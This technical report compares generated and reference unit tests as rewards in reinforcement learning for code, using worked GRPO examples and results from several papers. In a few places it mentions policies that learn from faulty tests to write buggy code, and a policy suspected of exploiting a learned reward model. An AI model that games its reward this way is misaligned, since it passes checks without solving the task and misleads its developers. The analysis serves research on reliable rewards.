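# Generated tests versus reference tests as the reward in reinforcement learning for code

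## What is being compared when a model trains on generated tests or on reference tests?

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model to write programs that work. The model writes several programs for each problem, a computer runs them on tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. A test, or "unit test", is an input paired with the output a correct program should return. People can write or check these tests, or a language model can write them. Since 2025, several research groups have trained the same model with each kind of test to find out how much worse it performs when it learns from tests that no person has written or checked.

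### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. In each training step, it samples a group of programs for every problem in a batch. The programs in a group differ because the sampling is random. Each program runs on the problem's tests, and the results determine its reward, which is a number. An update to the model's parameters then raises the probability of programs that earned a higher reward than the rest of their group and lowers the probability of those that earned a lower one. The next step repeats this with the updated policy. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 768 such steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, so nearly 800,000 programs were scored by tests rather than by human readers.

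Suppose the problem is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. For `[3, 3, 1]`, the answer is 1. A tempting but wrong program sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item, which here is 3. It still gives the right answer whenever the largest number appears only once, and most people would try lists like that first.

Test results can become a reward in two common ways. The all-tests-pass reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The fraction-passed reward is the share of tests it passes. Given the two tests "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" and "`[3, 3, 1]` gives 1", the program with the sorting bug gets an all-tests-pass reward of 0 and a fraction-passed reward of 0.5. Earlier work used versions of both. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave +1 only for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for a crash, and −1 for code that would not compile.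 *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a reward that rises linearly with the fraction passed, from −0.3 to +1.

### Where the tests come from and how they go wrong

Reference tests come with the problem, and researchers treat them as ground truth. People usually wrote or checked them, though they can still be wrong. Many come from a reference solution, a program that people accept as correct. Running it on an input gives the expected output, and the two together form a test. Generated tests come from a language model, which writes them either once before training or repeatedly during it. Without a reference solution, the model has to work out the expected output itself.

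Generated tests are attractive because reference tests are scarce and take a lot of work to produce. Le and colleagues report an average of 21.2 tests per problem for APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, but only three per problem for MBPP, a smaller set of basic exercises. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that deriving tests from reference solutions still takes work, since somebody has to produce good solutions. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method CURE, adds that the need for such solutions limits the amount and variety of training data. It also argues that writing a good test can be much easier than solving the problem. For example, one can see that the answer for `[3, 3, 1]` is 1 without knowing an algorithm.

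A generated test can still be weak, or it can be wrong. The test "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" is correct but weak, because the program with the sorting bug passes it. When a wrong program passes the tests, it is called a false accept. The test "`[3, 3, 1]` gives 3" is wrong, and a correct program fails it by returning 1. When a correct program fails the tests, it is called a false reject. This wrong test also lets the buggy program pass, because that program returns 3. A test writer that misreads the problem in the same way as the program writer will produce tests like this one, and the danger is clearest when one model writes both.

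Most papers call a false accept a false positive, because they count a pass as the positive result. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) does so, treating a whole test suite as a classifier that sorts programs into correct and incorrect. This report uses plainer terms because someone who thinks of a test as a bug detector would call the same error a false negative. Other papers report the complements of the two error rates. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, uses the true positive rate (the share of correct programs that pass) to measure whether tests are valid, and the true negative rate (the share of incorrect programs that fail) to measure how much they cover. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a method for generating tests for this kind of training, reaches a true positive rate of 91.4% and a true negative rate of 87.8%, so its tests reject 8.6% of correct programs and accept 12.2% of incorrect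 ones.

These rates give a rough estimate of how much bad tests shrink the reward gap between correct and incorrect programs. With the *Klear-CodeTest* figures and a reward of 1 only when all tests pass, a correct program earns 0.914 on average and an incorrect one 0.122. The difference is 0.792, compared with 1 for perfect tests. In general, it equals 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J and predicts that training stops improving the model and starts making it worse as J falls below zero, the point where correct and incorrect programs earn the same on average. Its experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduce that boundary.

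However, the calculation assumes that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. The sorting bug leads to the second kind of error because the test "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" accepts it every time. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to what happens once the policy has found the bug.

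### What the update does with a faulty reward

The usual update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Earlier methods trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. A program's advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of its push, is

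advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much a single update can change the policy.

Suppose a group of four programs for the example problem contains two correct ones, one with the sorting bug, and one that crashes. Under good reference tests and the all-tests-pass reward, they get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the weak test is the only test, the program with the sorting bug also passes, and the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The three passing programs then each get an advantage of +0.58, and the one that crashes gets −1.73. The table also covers the wrong test.

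| Tests that set the reward | Each correct program | Program with the sorting bug | Program that crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tests | reward 1, advantage +1 | reward 0, advantage −1 | reward 0, advantage −1 |
| Weak test: `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | reward 1, advantage +0.58 | reward 1, advantage +0.58 | reward 0, advantage −1.73 |
| Wrong test: `[3, 3, 1]` gives 3 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 1, advantage +1.73 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 |

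(These figures divide by the number of programs when computing the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention affects the estimate: dividing by one less than that number gives ±0.87 in the top row, and +0.5 and −1.5 for the weak test. The signs stay the same.)

So the weak test changes the buggy program's advantage from negative to positive, making it equal to that of the correct programs. The wrong test is worse because it gives the correct programs the same negative advantage as the program that crashes. It also gives the buggy program an advantage larger in size than any the reference tests produce, because the only passing program in a group scores far above the group's mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly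 all are wrong.

False accepts can also remove the training signal. If the crashing program is replaced with a third correct one, reference tests give the buggy program an advantage of −1.73, which makes the policy less likely to produce it. The weak test gives all four programs a reward of 1, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The same happens under any tests when no program in the group passes, which is the main complaint against the all-tests-pass reward on hard problems.

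The fraction-passed reward fills that gap, but it can reinforce a bug even when the tests are correct. Suppose the group holds two programs with the sorting bug and two that crash, and the tests are the correct pair "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2" and "`[3, 3, 1]` gives 1". The all-tests-pass reward is 0 for all four programs, so the update does nothing. The fraction-passed reward is 0.5 for each buggy program and 0 for each program that crashes. This gives the buggy programs an advantage of +1, so the policy learns to write the bug. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for their finding that the fraction-passed reward does not reliably help. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, the fraction-passed reward led early on, but at the end the model solved 40.9% of held-out problems with a single program, against 40.6% for the all-tests-pass reward. With a different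 4-billion-parameter model, the fraction-passed reward finished behind, at 44.2% against 46.4%.

Their experiments used trusted tests throughout, and the choice may weigh differently when some tests are wrong. If one test in ten asks for a wrong output, a correct program earns 0 under the all-tests-pass reward and 0.9 under the other. The main comparisons do not agree on a form either. Fan and colleagues pay for a full pass when they train on reference tests, while Wang and colleagues count the reference tests a program passes. (A count and a fraction come to the same thing in GRPO, since dividing every reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged.)

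### Measuring the result

The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves with a single program. It can be estimated by sampling many programs per problem and taking the fraction that are correct. Fan and colleagues instead generate one program per problem, choosing the most likely token at each step. A program counts as correct if it passes whatever tests the evaluation uses. On the weak test, the group of four above would score 0.75, although only half of its programs are right. A comparison therefore needs independent tests, which neither training run used for its reward.

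Generated tests can also be used without training, in best-of-N, where the model samples N programs for a problem and keeps the one that passes the most tests. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) samples ten programs, has a model write three tests for each, pools the tests and removes duplicates. Best-of-N can work even with rather poor tests. Wang and colleagues show why, using a simplified model in which tests err independently. As the number of tests grows, a correct program almost surely outscores an incorrect one, provided that correct tests catch the incorrect program more often than incorrect tests favour it.

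Success at best-of-N is still only indirect evidence about training. In best-of-N, a bad test leads to one bad choice without changing the policy. In training, the same test shapes the policy that writes the next programs, and those programs are then scored by more tests that miss the same errors.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A direct comparison has two training runs, a reference arm and a generated arm, that differ only in the tests that set the reward. Both should start from the same policy, since some models gain far more from this training than others. They should also train on the same problems, which is easy to overlook when a method selects its own. Fan and colleagues, for example, drop problems on which the model's programs and tests interact too uniformly, which leaves between 990 and 1,396 of 5,000 problems, depending on the model. If only one arm used such a filter,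 the filter's effect would look like an effect of the tests.

The number of training steps matters because two rewards that produce equal results at the end can produce quite different results partway through, as Li and colleagues found. A comparison that stops early may favor the reward that brings faster gains at first. The number of tests per problem should also match, because a larger suite has more chances to catch a bug. Comparing sixteen generated tests with MBPP's three would mix the effect of who wrote the tests with the effect of how many there are. The sampling settings and the form of the reward should match too. Most importantly, both models should be evaluated on the same independent tests, scored in the same way.

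The two arms of a comparison may differ in where the tests come from and what errors they contain, but in practice they often differ in other ways too. The reference arm in *ZeroCoder* has the same model write both tests and programs, and it rewards the test writing using reference solutions as well as reference tests. Generated arms, meanwhile, usually use some trusted information. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that CURE needs no reference solutions but uses reference tests to label the programs from which its test writer learns. UTRL, another method that trains a test writer against a program writer, uses reference programs during training. A result in which generated tests match reference tests may therefore show only that trusted labels helped at an earlier stage, so one has to check where each experiment used them.

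## How well do tests work as a reward when the test writer is never trained alongside the policy?

In the simplest form of training on generated tests, the test writer never learns from the policy's programs. A tool or model writes the tests before training starts, or a fixed model supplies them during training. Papers that use this setup often don't compare it with training on reference tests. Two also report results for a policy trained on a dataset's own tests, though neither comparison fully isolates the effect of the tests. In one, automatic tests produced a third of the gain that the dataset's tests did, while in the other, the generated tests did better.

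### From automatic tools to imagined tests

Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, generated tests with EvoSuite, an existing tool, rather than a language model. They ran it on 100,000 documented Java functions from GitHub, then converted the tests and function headers into Python. Because the tests describe what the original function does, that function in effect served as the reference solution. After dropping functions with fewer than two tests, or whose tests all expected the same result, they had 5,572 problems. They then removed every problem that the untrained policy could not solve in 100 attempts, which left 2,229.

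The policy was PanGu-Coder, a 300-million-parameter model, very small by current standards. Training used an actor-critic method, common before GRPO, in which a second network predicts rewards. The reward grew with the square root of the fraction of tests passed, so the first test passed added more than the last. One run used MBPP's 374 training problems and their tests, another used only the automatic tests, and others mixed the two.

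| Tests used in training | pass@1 on MBPP | pass@1 on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| MBPP's own tests | 25.5 | 17.4 |
| Automatic tests only | 18.9 | 17.2 |
| Both, with less weight on the automatic tests | 24.5 | 18.2 |

On MBPP, training with the automatic tests raised the score by 3.3 points, a third of the 9.9 points gained with MBPP's own tests. When the model wrote only its single most likely program, it scored 21.8% after training with the automatic tests, no better than the 22.0% before training, and 28.6% after training with MBPP's tests. On HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems that neither arm had trained on, the automatic tests brought a gain of 1.4 points and MBPP's tests 1.6, though this evaluation has only 163 HumanEval problems, so 1.6 points is fewer than three of them. Much of the gap on MBPP may therefore come from training on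 MBPP's kind of problem rather than from having better tests.

The arms also differed in the correct programs they started with. Training kept a store of correct programs and reused them as if the policy had just written them and earned full reward. In the reference arm, this store began with MBPP's own solutions, which the policy could imitate from the first step, while the generated arm's store began empty because the original solutions were in Java, so the policy had to find correct programs itself.

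Two years later, *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used no reference solutions and worked at a much larger scale. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 124,000 questions from existing datasets and generated about twenty tests for each, including the expected outputs. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, wrote one program per question, and *ACECODER* discarded every test that this program failed. It also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, leaving 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests, about 16 per question.

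They trained on the harder quarter of these questions with the all-tests-pass reward. The results depended heavily on the starting model. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no instruction tuning, rose from 44.4 to 52.3 on average across the benchmarks after only 80 steps. On HumanEval-Plus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, it rose from 53.0 to 78.0. The instruction-tuned version already scored 86.0 there, and its average rose only from 55.2 to 55.9. On LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of competition problems, the base model did not improve, scoring 28.7 before training and 28.5 after.

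The main experiments did not include training on human-written tests, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from human tests the generated tests achieve. The experiments instead compare running the generated tests directly with using a reward model, a network trained to predict which programs pass more of them. Starting from the base model, training with the tests led to an average score of 52.3, compared with 49.1 for the reward model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, the reward model did slightly better, with an average of 51.5 compared with 50.9 for the tests.

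AceCoder's filter keeps a test when two models agree on it. *HARDTESTGEN* evaluated this filter on tests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 165 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, with 50 programs per problem. The filtered tests rejected 2.6% of correct programs but accepted 32.5% of wrong ones. So agreement between models works quite well for removing tests with wrong expected outputs, but does little about tests that are too weak to catch wrong programs.

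The filter may even make the tests weaker. One of the AtCoder problems asks for the most expensive meal that combines a main dish with a side dish, where some pairs are forbidden. Each menu can have up to 100,000 dishes. None of the surviving tests had more than five dishes on a menu, so a program that tries every pair passed them all, although it would run out of time on a large menu. A model that has to work out the expected output itself keeps to inputs it can handle. It is more likely to make a mistake on a longer input, and then the filter removes the test.

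A simple fix is to have the model write a slow solution that tries every possibility. Such a program is easier to get right than a fast one, and it can compute the expected outputs for small inputs. One more input, of maximum size, checks only whether a program finishes in time. This method reduced false accepts to 17.7% and false rejects to 2.2%, and it raised the reward gap between correct and incorrect programs from 0.65 to 0.80.

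### Building a suite around a reference solution

When a problem has an accepted solution, the model that writes the tests does not need to produce any outputs. It writes the inputs directly or writes a small program, called a generator, that produces them. A second program, the validator, checks that each input obeys the rules in the problem statement. The accepted solution is then run on the inputs that pass to get the expected outputs.

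The full HARDTESTGEN method, which produced the HardTests dataset of 26,600 problems, uses a fixed test writer, GPT-4o. GPT-4o first writes ten small inputs directly. It then writes a generator for random inputs within the problem's limits, or one generator per kind of answer for answers such as "Yes" or "No". Finally, it describes several bad solutions, works out which inputs would make them fail or run too slowly, and writes generators for those inputs. The method runs up to eight human-written solutions on the generated inputs and treats the outputs as correct if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The average suite has 39 tests, and the model calls cost about 23 cents per problem.

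*HARDTESTGEN* also measured what each kind of input adds by checking programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct against the contest sites' own verdicts. With only the directly written inputs, 42% of accepted programs were correct. Adding the random generators raised this to 65%, and adding the targeted ones raised it to 79%. The suite accepted about 92% of correct programs at every stage. All three versions used outputs from trusted solutions, so the whole improvement came from covering cases that the simpler inputs missed.

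The full suite still misses many cases. On the hardest group of problems, only 56% of the programs that passed it were correct, so nearly half of the programs earning full reward would be wrong. For programs by GPT-4o, the figure was 82%. This precision depends on how many of the programs are correct to begin with, so the same suite gives a more reliable reward to a stronger policy.

Invalid inputs are the other error that survives, because a reference solution guarantees correct outputs only for inputs that the problem allows. Suppose the problem about the second-largest distinct number states that every list contains at least two distinct numbers. The input `[4, 4]` violates this condition. One correct program might crash on it, another might return 4, and a third might return nothing. If the reference solution returns 4, then 4 becomes the expected output, and the other two programs fail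 despite being correct.

The validator is meant to catch such inputs, but a model writes the validator too, and HARDTESTGEN's instructions let the model skip any rule that would take too long to check or make the code too complicated. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an invalid test that the validator accepted. The problem gives the shape of a tree and, for each vertex, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program must recover the edge lengths, which are whole numbers of at least 1. The test is a chain of eight vertices whose first two sums are 32 and 28. Moving from the first vertex to the second brings seven vertices closer and leaves one further away, so the sums should differ by six times the length of the first edge. That edge would then have a length of 2/3, which the problem forbids.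 The reference solution printed 0 for it, and correct programs by Qwen3-32B failed the test.

Generated tests often use inputs that the problem forbids. For about 3,300 problems with roughly 200 raw tests each, the validators rejected some 30% of the tests, and a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted ones were still invalid. At that rate, a suite of 40 accepted tests would contain four invalid ones on average. If each of those rejected most correct programs, a correct program would almost never receive the all-tests-pass reward. Training on such suites still produced the good results described below, so either correct programs usually give the same output as the reference solution even on forbidden inputs, or the harmful tests are concentrated in a small share of the problems.

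### A generated suite against a dataset's own tests

*HARDTESTGEN* tested directly whether better tests make a better policy. It trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, with the same GRPO settings and the all-tests-pass reward. One run used the tests from TACO, an existing dataset of competition problems, and the other used the HardTests suites. It then evaluated the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

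The untrained model solved 38.5% of the problems with a single program. Training on TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training on HardTests raised it to 39.4%. With ten programs per problem, the chance that at least one was correct rose from 56.2% to 57.1% after training on TACO's tests and to 64.8% after training on HardTests.

The generated suite, HardTests, beat the tests that came with the dataset, TACO. This is less surprising given that TACO's test inputs also come from a language model, with outputs from a reference solution, so the comparison is between an older generated suite and a newer one. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, TACO's tests rejected about a fifth of the correct programs, while HardTests rejected 8%. Of the programs that TACO's tests accepted, 39% were wrong, compared with 21% for HardTests.

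The single-program result is also weak evidence that the tests mattered, because a difference of 2.5 points is fewer than three problems out of 105. In a separate experiment on the same benchmark, a model fine-tuned only on programs that had failed the tests scored 34.0%, and one fine-tuned on randomly chosen programs scored 32.8%. Failed programs seem unlikely to be better training data than a mixture that includes correct ones, so differences of a point or two may well be chance. The ten-program result, a gap of about eight problems, is stronger evidence.

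The experiment does show that the tests supplied with a dataset are not automatically an upper bound on how well generated tests can do. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. If training with generated tests only does as well as training with reference tests like these, it has matched a rather poor reward.

### RobustTests, and four suites that nearly tie

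RobustTests, the method of Zhang and colleagues, looks for the missing cases by starting from faulty programs. Given a problem and its solution, the language model Kimi-K2 writes many subtly wrong programs. The method keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and only one for each pattern of passes and failures. It then gives these programs to Kimi-K2 in batches and instructs it to write tests that the reference solution passes and at least one of the faulty programs fails. The validator removes invalid inputs, the reference solution recomputes every output, and the method discards tests that catch no faulty program.

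The tree problem, for instance, had 177 existing tests and 12 usable faulty programs, from which the model wrote 75 new tests. The validator removed two tests, and two more caught none of the faulty programs, leaving 248. The last step groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch and picks from the groups in turn, so that the final 40 do not all find the same bug.

The reward is graded as well. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the fraction passed for anything in between. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that one of 40 tests is invalid and all eight programs in a group fail it. Four programs are correct and pass the other 39 tests, while the other four have a bug and pass only 29. Under the all-tests-pass reward, all eight get 0 and the policy learns nothing. Under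 the graded reward, the correct programs get 0.0975 and the buggy ones 0.0725, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with perfect tests.

In a group like this, the factor of one-tenth cancels out. That fits the finding that any factor between 0.05 and 0.20 worked about equally well, while a factor of zero clearly hurt. But the graded reward cannot help when a wrong program passes every test, including the invalid one. That program then earns 1.1, and the correct programs still get a negative advantage.

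Zhang and colleagues compared RobustTests with four other ways of building test suites. Every run trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on the same set of about 3,300 problems, which the model could solve sometimes but not always. Each problem had about 40 tests. In naive generation, a model writes whole tests, which are then checked and revised using the reference solution. CodeContests+ (2025) uses generators and validators, much like HardTests. CodeContests-O (2026) runs correct and incorrect solutions on its tests and repeatedly revises the tests based on the results.

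| Tests that set the reward | Form of reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive generation | all tests pass | 65.75 | 35.41 |
| HardTests | all tests pass | 65.25 | 35.65 |
| CodeContests+ | all tests pass | 65.41 | 35.56 |
| CodeContests-O | all tests pass | 66.21 | 36.43 |
| RobustTests | all tests pass | 67.84 | 38.47 |
| RobustTests | graded | 68.39 | 38.50 |

RobustTests leads CodeContests+ by three points on LiveCodeBench, with 2.4 points coming from the tests and about 0.6 from the graded reward. The graded reward helps more when the tests are worse, adding 0.9 points with CodeContests+ and 1.2 with a version of RobustTests without the validator.

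Policies trained with the other four suites score within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench, with naive generation slightly above HardTests. This is odd, because HardTests was much better at sorting right programs from wrong ones. There are several possible reasons, and more than one may apply.

All four suites, including the "naive" one, take their expected outputs from a reference solution. The most damaging kind of error, a wrong expected output for a valid input, is therefore rare in all of them, and they differ mainly in how many bugs they miss. That difference shrinks when the policy is strong. Going from directly written inputs to the full HardTests suite raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 42% to 79% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 81% to 93% for GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B probably behaves more like GPT-4o, particularly on problems it can already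 solve some of the time.

The limit of 40 tests may also lower some suites' scores. CodeContests+ normally has about 100 tests per problem. Using RobustTests' selection step without adding any of its new tests raised the LiveCodeBench score from 65.41 to 66.91. Half of the possible improvement therefore came from choosing a more varied 40, and the full CodeContests+ suite might score higher than the table shows. Each suite has only one score, with no measure of variation between runs, so the order of the four may be due to chance.

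Two missing baselines limit what we can conclude from the comparison about generated tests in general. The comparison doesn't include a score for Qwen3-32B before training, so the four tied suites may have helped equally or not at all. It also has no arm trained on the complete official tests. If that arm had scored 66, ordinary generated suites would already work as well as the official tests for this policy. If it had scored 72, even RobustTests would fall well short of them.

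A training arm that uses official tests as the reward is hard to build, because contest sites keep most of their official tests private. *HARDTESTGEN* measured test quality partly by submitting programs to the sites and collecting the verdicts, but this is far too slow for a training run that scores hundreds of thousands of programs. It also used AtCoder's official tests, which have been available, so a smaller comparison on AtCoder problems alone looks feasible.

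### When nothing corrects the outputs

All of these suites need a reference solution for every problem. Without one, the test writer's own accuracy becomes the main limit. UTRL and ZeroCoder include untrained test writers as baselines for the ones they train. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai et al., 2025) compared three fixed test writers as reward sources for the same policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

The first test writer was plain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second was UTGen, from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, which was trained on a fixed set of examples. The third, ATGEN, was trained by reinforcement learning. It is given a problem and a buggy program, and is rewarded for writing a test that has the correct expected output and that the program fails. As ATGEN improves, its training switches to bugs that its current tests miss. The buggy programs come from GPT-4o-mini, not from the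 policy that later trains on the tests. ATGEN's training also uses trusted information, since a reference solution checks the outputs and human-written tests confirm that the buggy programs are wrong.

On 911 pairs of a problem and a buggy program, the expected output was right in 27% of plain Qwen's tests, 32% of UTGen's and 74% of ATGEN's. The policy trained on ATGEN's tests did better than the policies trained on the other two generators' tests on both APPS and Codeforces problems.

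The training curves show part of the reason. The reward in these runs was the average of three scores, two of them for formatting. With plain Qwen as the test writer, the average levelled off at around 0.7 within the first 50 steps. The policy was already getting the maximum formatting scores by then, so its score for passing tests must have been only about 0.1. With ATGEN, the average went higher and kept rising. After step 50, the policy also passed a much larger share of tests with ATGEN than with UTGen, where the share stayed low and flat.

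Each curve counts the policy's passes on one test writer's own tests, some of which have wrong expected outputs. If the accuracies above carry over to training, even a perfect policy would pass only about a quarter of plain Qwen's tests and a third of UTGen's, compared with three-quarters of ATGEN's. The curves would therefore sit at very different heights even if the three policies were equally good. Li and colleagues read the flat curves as a sign that the policy had stopped learning from the weaker tests, but the scores on APPS and Codeforces are better evidence because they do not depend on the generated tests.

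The paper also concludes that ATGEN's tests can replace human-written ones in training, although it includes no training run on human-written tests. It compares the two only in best-of-N selection on APPS, where using ten ATGEN tests per problem selected a correct solution 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% for UTGen's tests and 38.3% for human-written tests.

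## Can a test writer trained on one model replace reference tests for another?

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison missing from ATGEN by training a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in two separate runs of 150 steps each. The reward came from reference tests in one run and, in the other, from tests written by ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, a smaller model they had already trained with their method, CURE. They then measured how often the 14B model's programs were correct, how often its own tests were correct, and how often best-of-N found a correct program when the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests. They call the gains from the two runs "comparable" on all three measures.

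The text gives no numbers for these gains, but a longer run gives a sense of their scale. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model with CURE and reference tests for 350 steps, its share of correct programs rose by 2.2 to 11.1 points across five benchmarks, with an average gain of 6.3. If training with generated tests had produced an average gain two points smaller, the final scores would look close, but about a third of the improvement would be lost.

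### How CURE trains the test writer

In CURE, one model learns to write both programs and tests. For each problem in a training step, it samples 16 programs and 16 tests, and every program runs on all the generated and reference tests. A program's reward depends only on the reference tests it passes, so CURE still uses reference tests as the reward for writing programs.

The reference tests also determine the reward for each generated test, because a program counts as correct only if it passes every reference test. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails it, the generated test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

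Suppose the model has written four programs and four tests for the problem about the second-largest distinct number. Two of the programs are correct, one has the sorting bug, and one crashes.

| Generated test | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[3, 3, 1]` gives 1 | pass | none | 2 | +1.34 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2 | pass | the sorting bug | 1 | +0.45 |
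| `[3, 3, 1]` gives 7 | fail | none | 0 | −0.45 |
| `[3, 3, 1]` gives 3 | fail | the sorting bug | −1 | −1.34 |

The model learns to prefer the strong test to the weak one, and learns most firmly to avoid the wrong test that favours a buggy program. A simpler reward, 1 if every correct program passes and 0 otherwise, would treat the strong and weak tests as equally good. Wang and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with that reward for 100 steps. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward.

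Wang and colleagues made the test writer, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, by training Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, with CURE for 50 steps. They call the later run "label-free", which is true only if we don't count the reference tests they used to train the test writer.

The test writer and the policy may have trained on the same problems. CURE's training set was 4,500 of the easier problems in CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems. Wang and colleagues name no other training set when they describe the comparison, so the policy probably trained on these problems too. If so, the test writer had already trained on them with the reference tests that its own tests were meant to replace. The method would be most useful on problems without reference tests, and the comparison may not include any.

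The overlap may not matter much, because the skill carries over to new problems. On 200 CodeContests problems kept out of training, 72.2% of ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests were correct, compared with 43.6% of Qwen3-4B's. On MBPP, the shares were 83.3% and 76.5%. The scores are higher still on LiveCodeBench and on LiveBench, a benchmark designed to avoid questions that models saw in training. However, Wang and colleagues checked those tests against programs that another model, QwQ-32B, had written and that had passed all the reference tests. This presumably leaves out the problems that QwQ-32B could not solve.

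Because the labels come from the reference tests, the test writer can learn to miss the same bugs they miss. Suppose the only reference test for the example problem is "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2". The program with the sorting bug now counts as correct. That program fails the good test "`[3, 3, 1]` gives 1", so the test's reward drops from 2 to 0. The weak test still earns 1, because the crashing program fails it. The update therefore pushes the model away from tests that find bugs the reference tests miss. A test writer trained with weak reference tests could match them and still judge programs poorly.

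*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same people, similarly depended on earlier labels. It trained an agent to operate a computer and found that a learned reward for each step worked better than human-written scripts that check the outcome, but the reward model had learned partly from such outcomes. Computer use is also a different task from writing code, where *RLAnything* still relies on the dataset's tests to decide which programs are correct.

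### The quantity behind the reward

CURE's reward for tests is an estimate of how far a correct program can expect to beat a wrong one on a single generated test:

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

Here p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The formula assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The correct program gains a point on the wrong program when the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise, both programs get the same result on the test.

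Suppose three-quarters of the generated tests are correct, and take the two rates measured under CURE's reward, 36.5% and 9.1%. Then

μ = 0.75 × 0.635 − 0.25 × 0.091 ≈ 0.45.

With 16 tests, a correct program passes 12 on average and a wrong one passes between four and five, so the correct program leads by about seven tests. With the rates measured under the simpler reward, μ is about 0.40 and the lead is just over six tests.

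When the suite has only one generated test, this μ equals J, the gap in average reward discussed earlier. It therefore applies to training as well as to best-of-N, and helps explain how tests with so many errors could work as a reward. When programs earn a point for each test they pass, a correct program keeps its lead of about seven tests. Under the all-tests-pass reward, a correct program would earn something only if all 16 tests were correct, which has a probability of about 1%. CURE normally counts tests passed. If the generated arm did the same, the form of the reward may have mattered as much as the quality of the tests.

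The condition given earlier for best-of-N to work with many tests is that μ is above zero. When it is, according to a theorem by Wang and colleagues, a correct program outscores a wrong one on m tests with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−μ²m/8).

For a μ of 0.45, this guarantees a probability of only about 33% with 16 tests and 92% with 100. The bound is far below the actual probability, which is already above 99% with 16 tests if errors are independent. In experiments on HumanEval-Plus, *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) sampled 200 programs and 100 tests for each problem. Using more of the tests led to better choices among the programs, across several combinations of program writer and test writer.

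### Bugs that more tests do not catch

The theorem uses a single value of p_01, as if every wrong program had the same chance of passing each correct test, independently of the others. In practice, some bugs are harder to catch than others. An average of about 36% could mean that 90% of wrong programs pass 29% of the correct tests and the other 10% pass all of them. For a wrong program that passes all of them, p_01 is 1, so the first term of μ disappears and μ is zero or negative. More tests from the same writer will then never put a correct program ahead of it.

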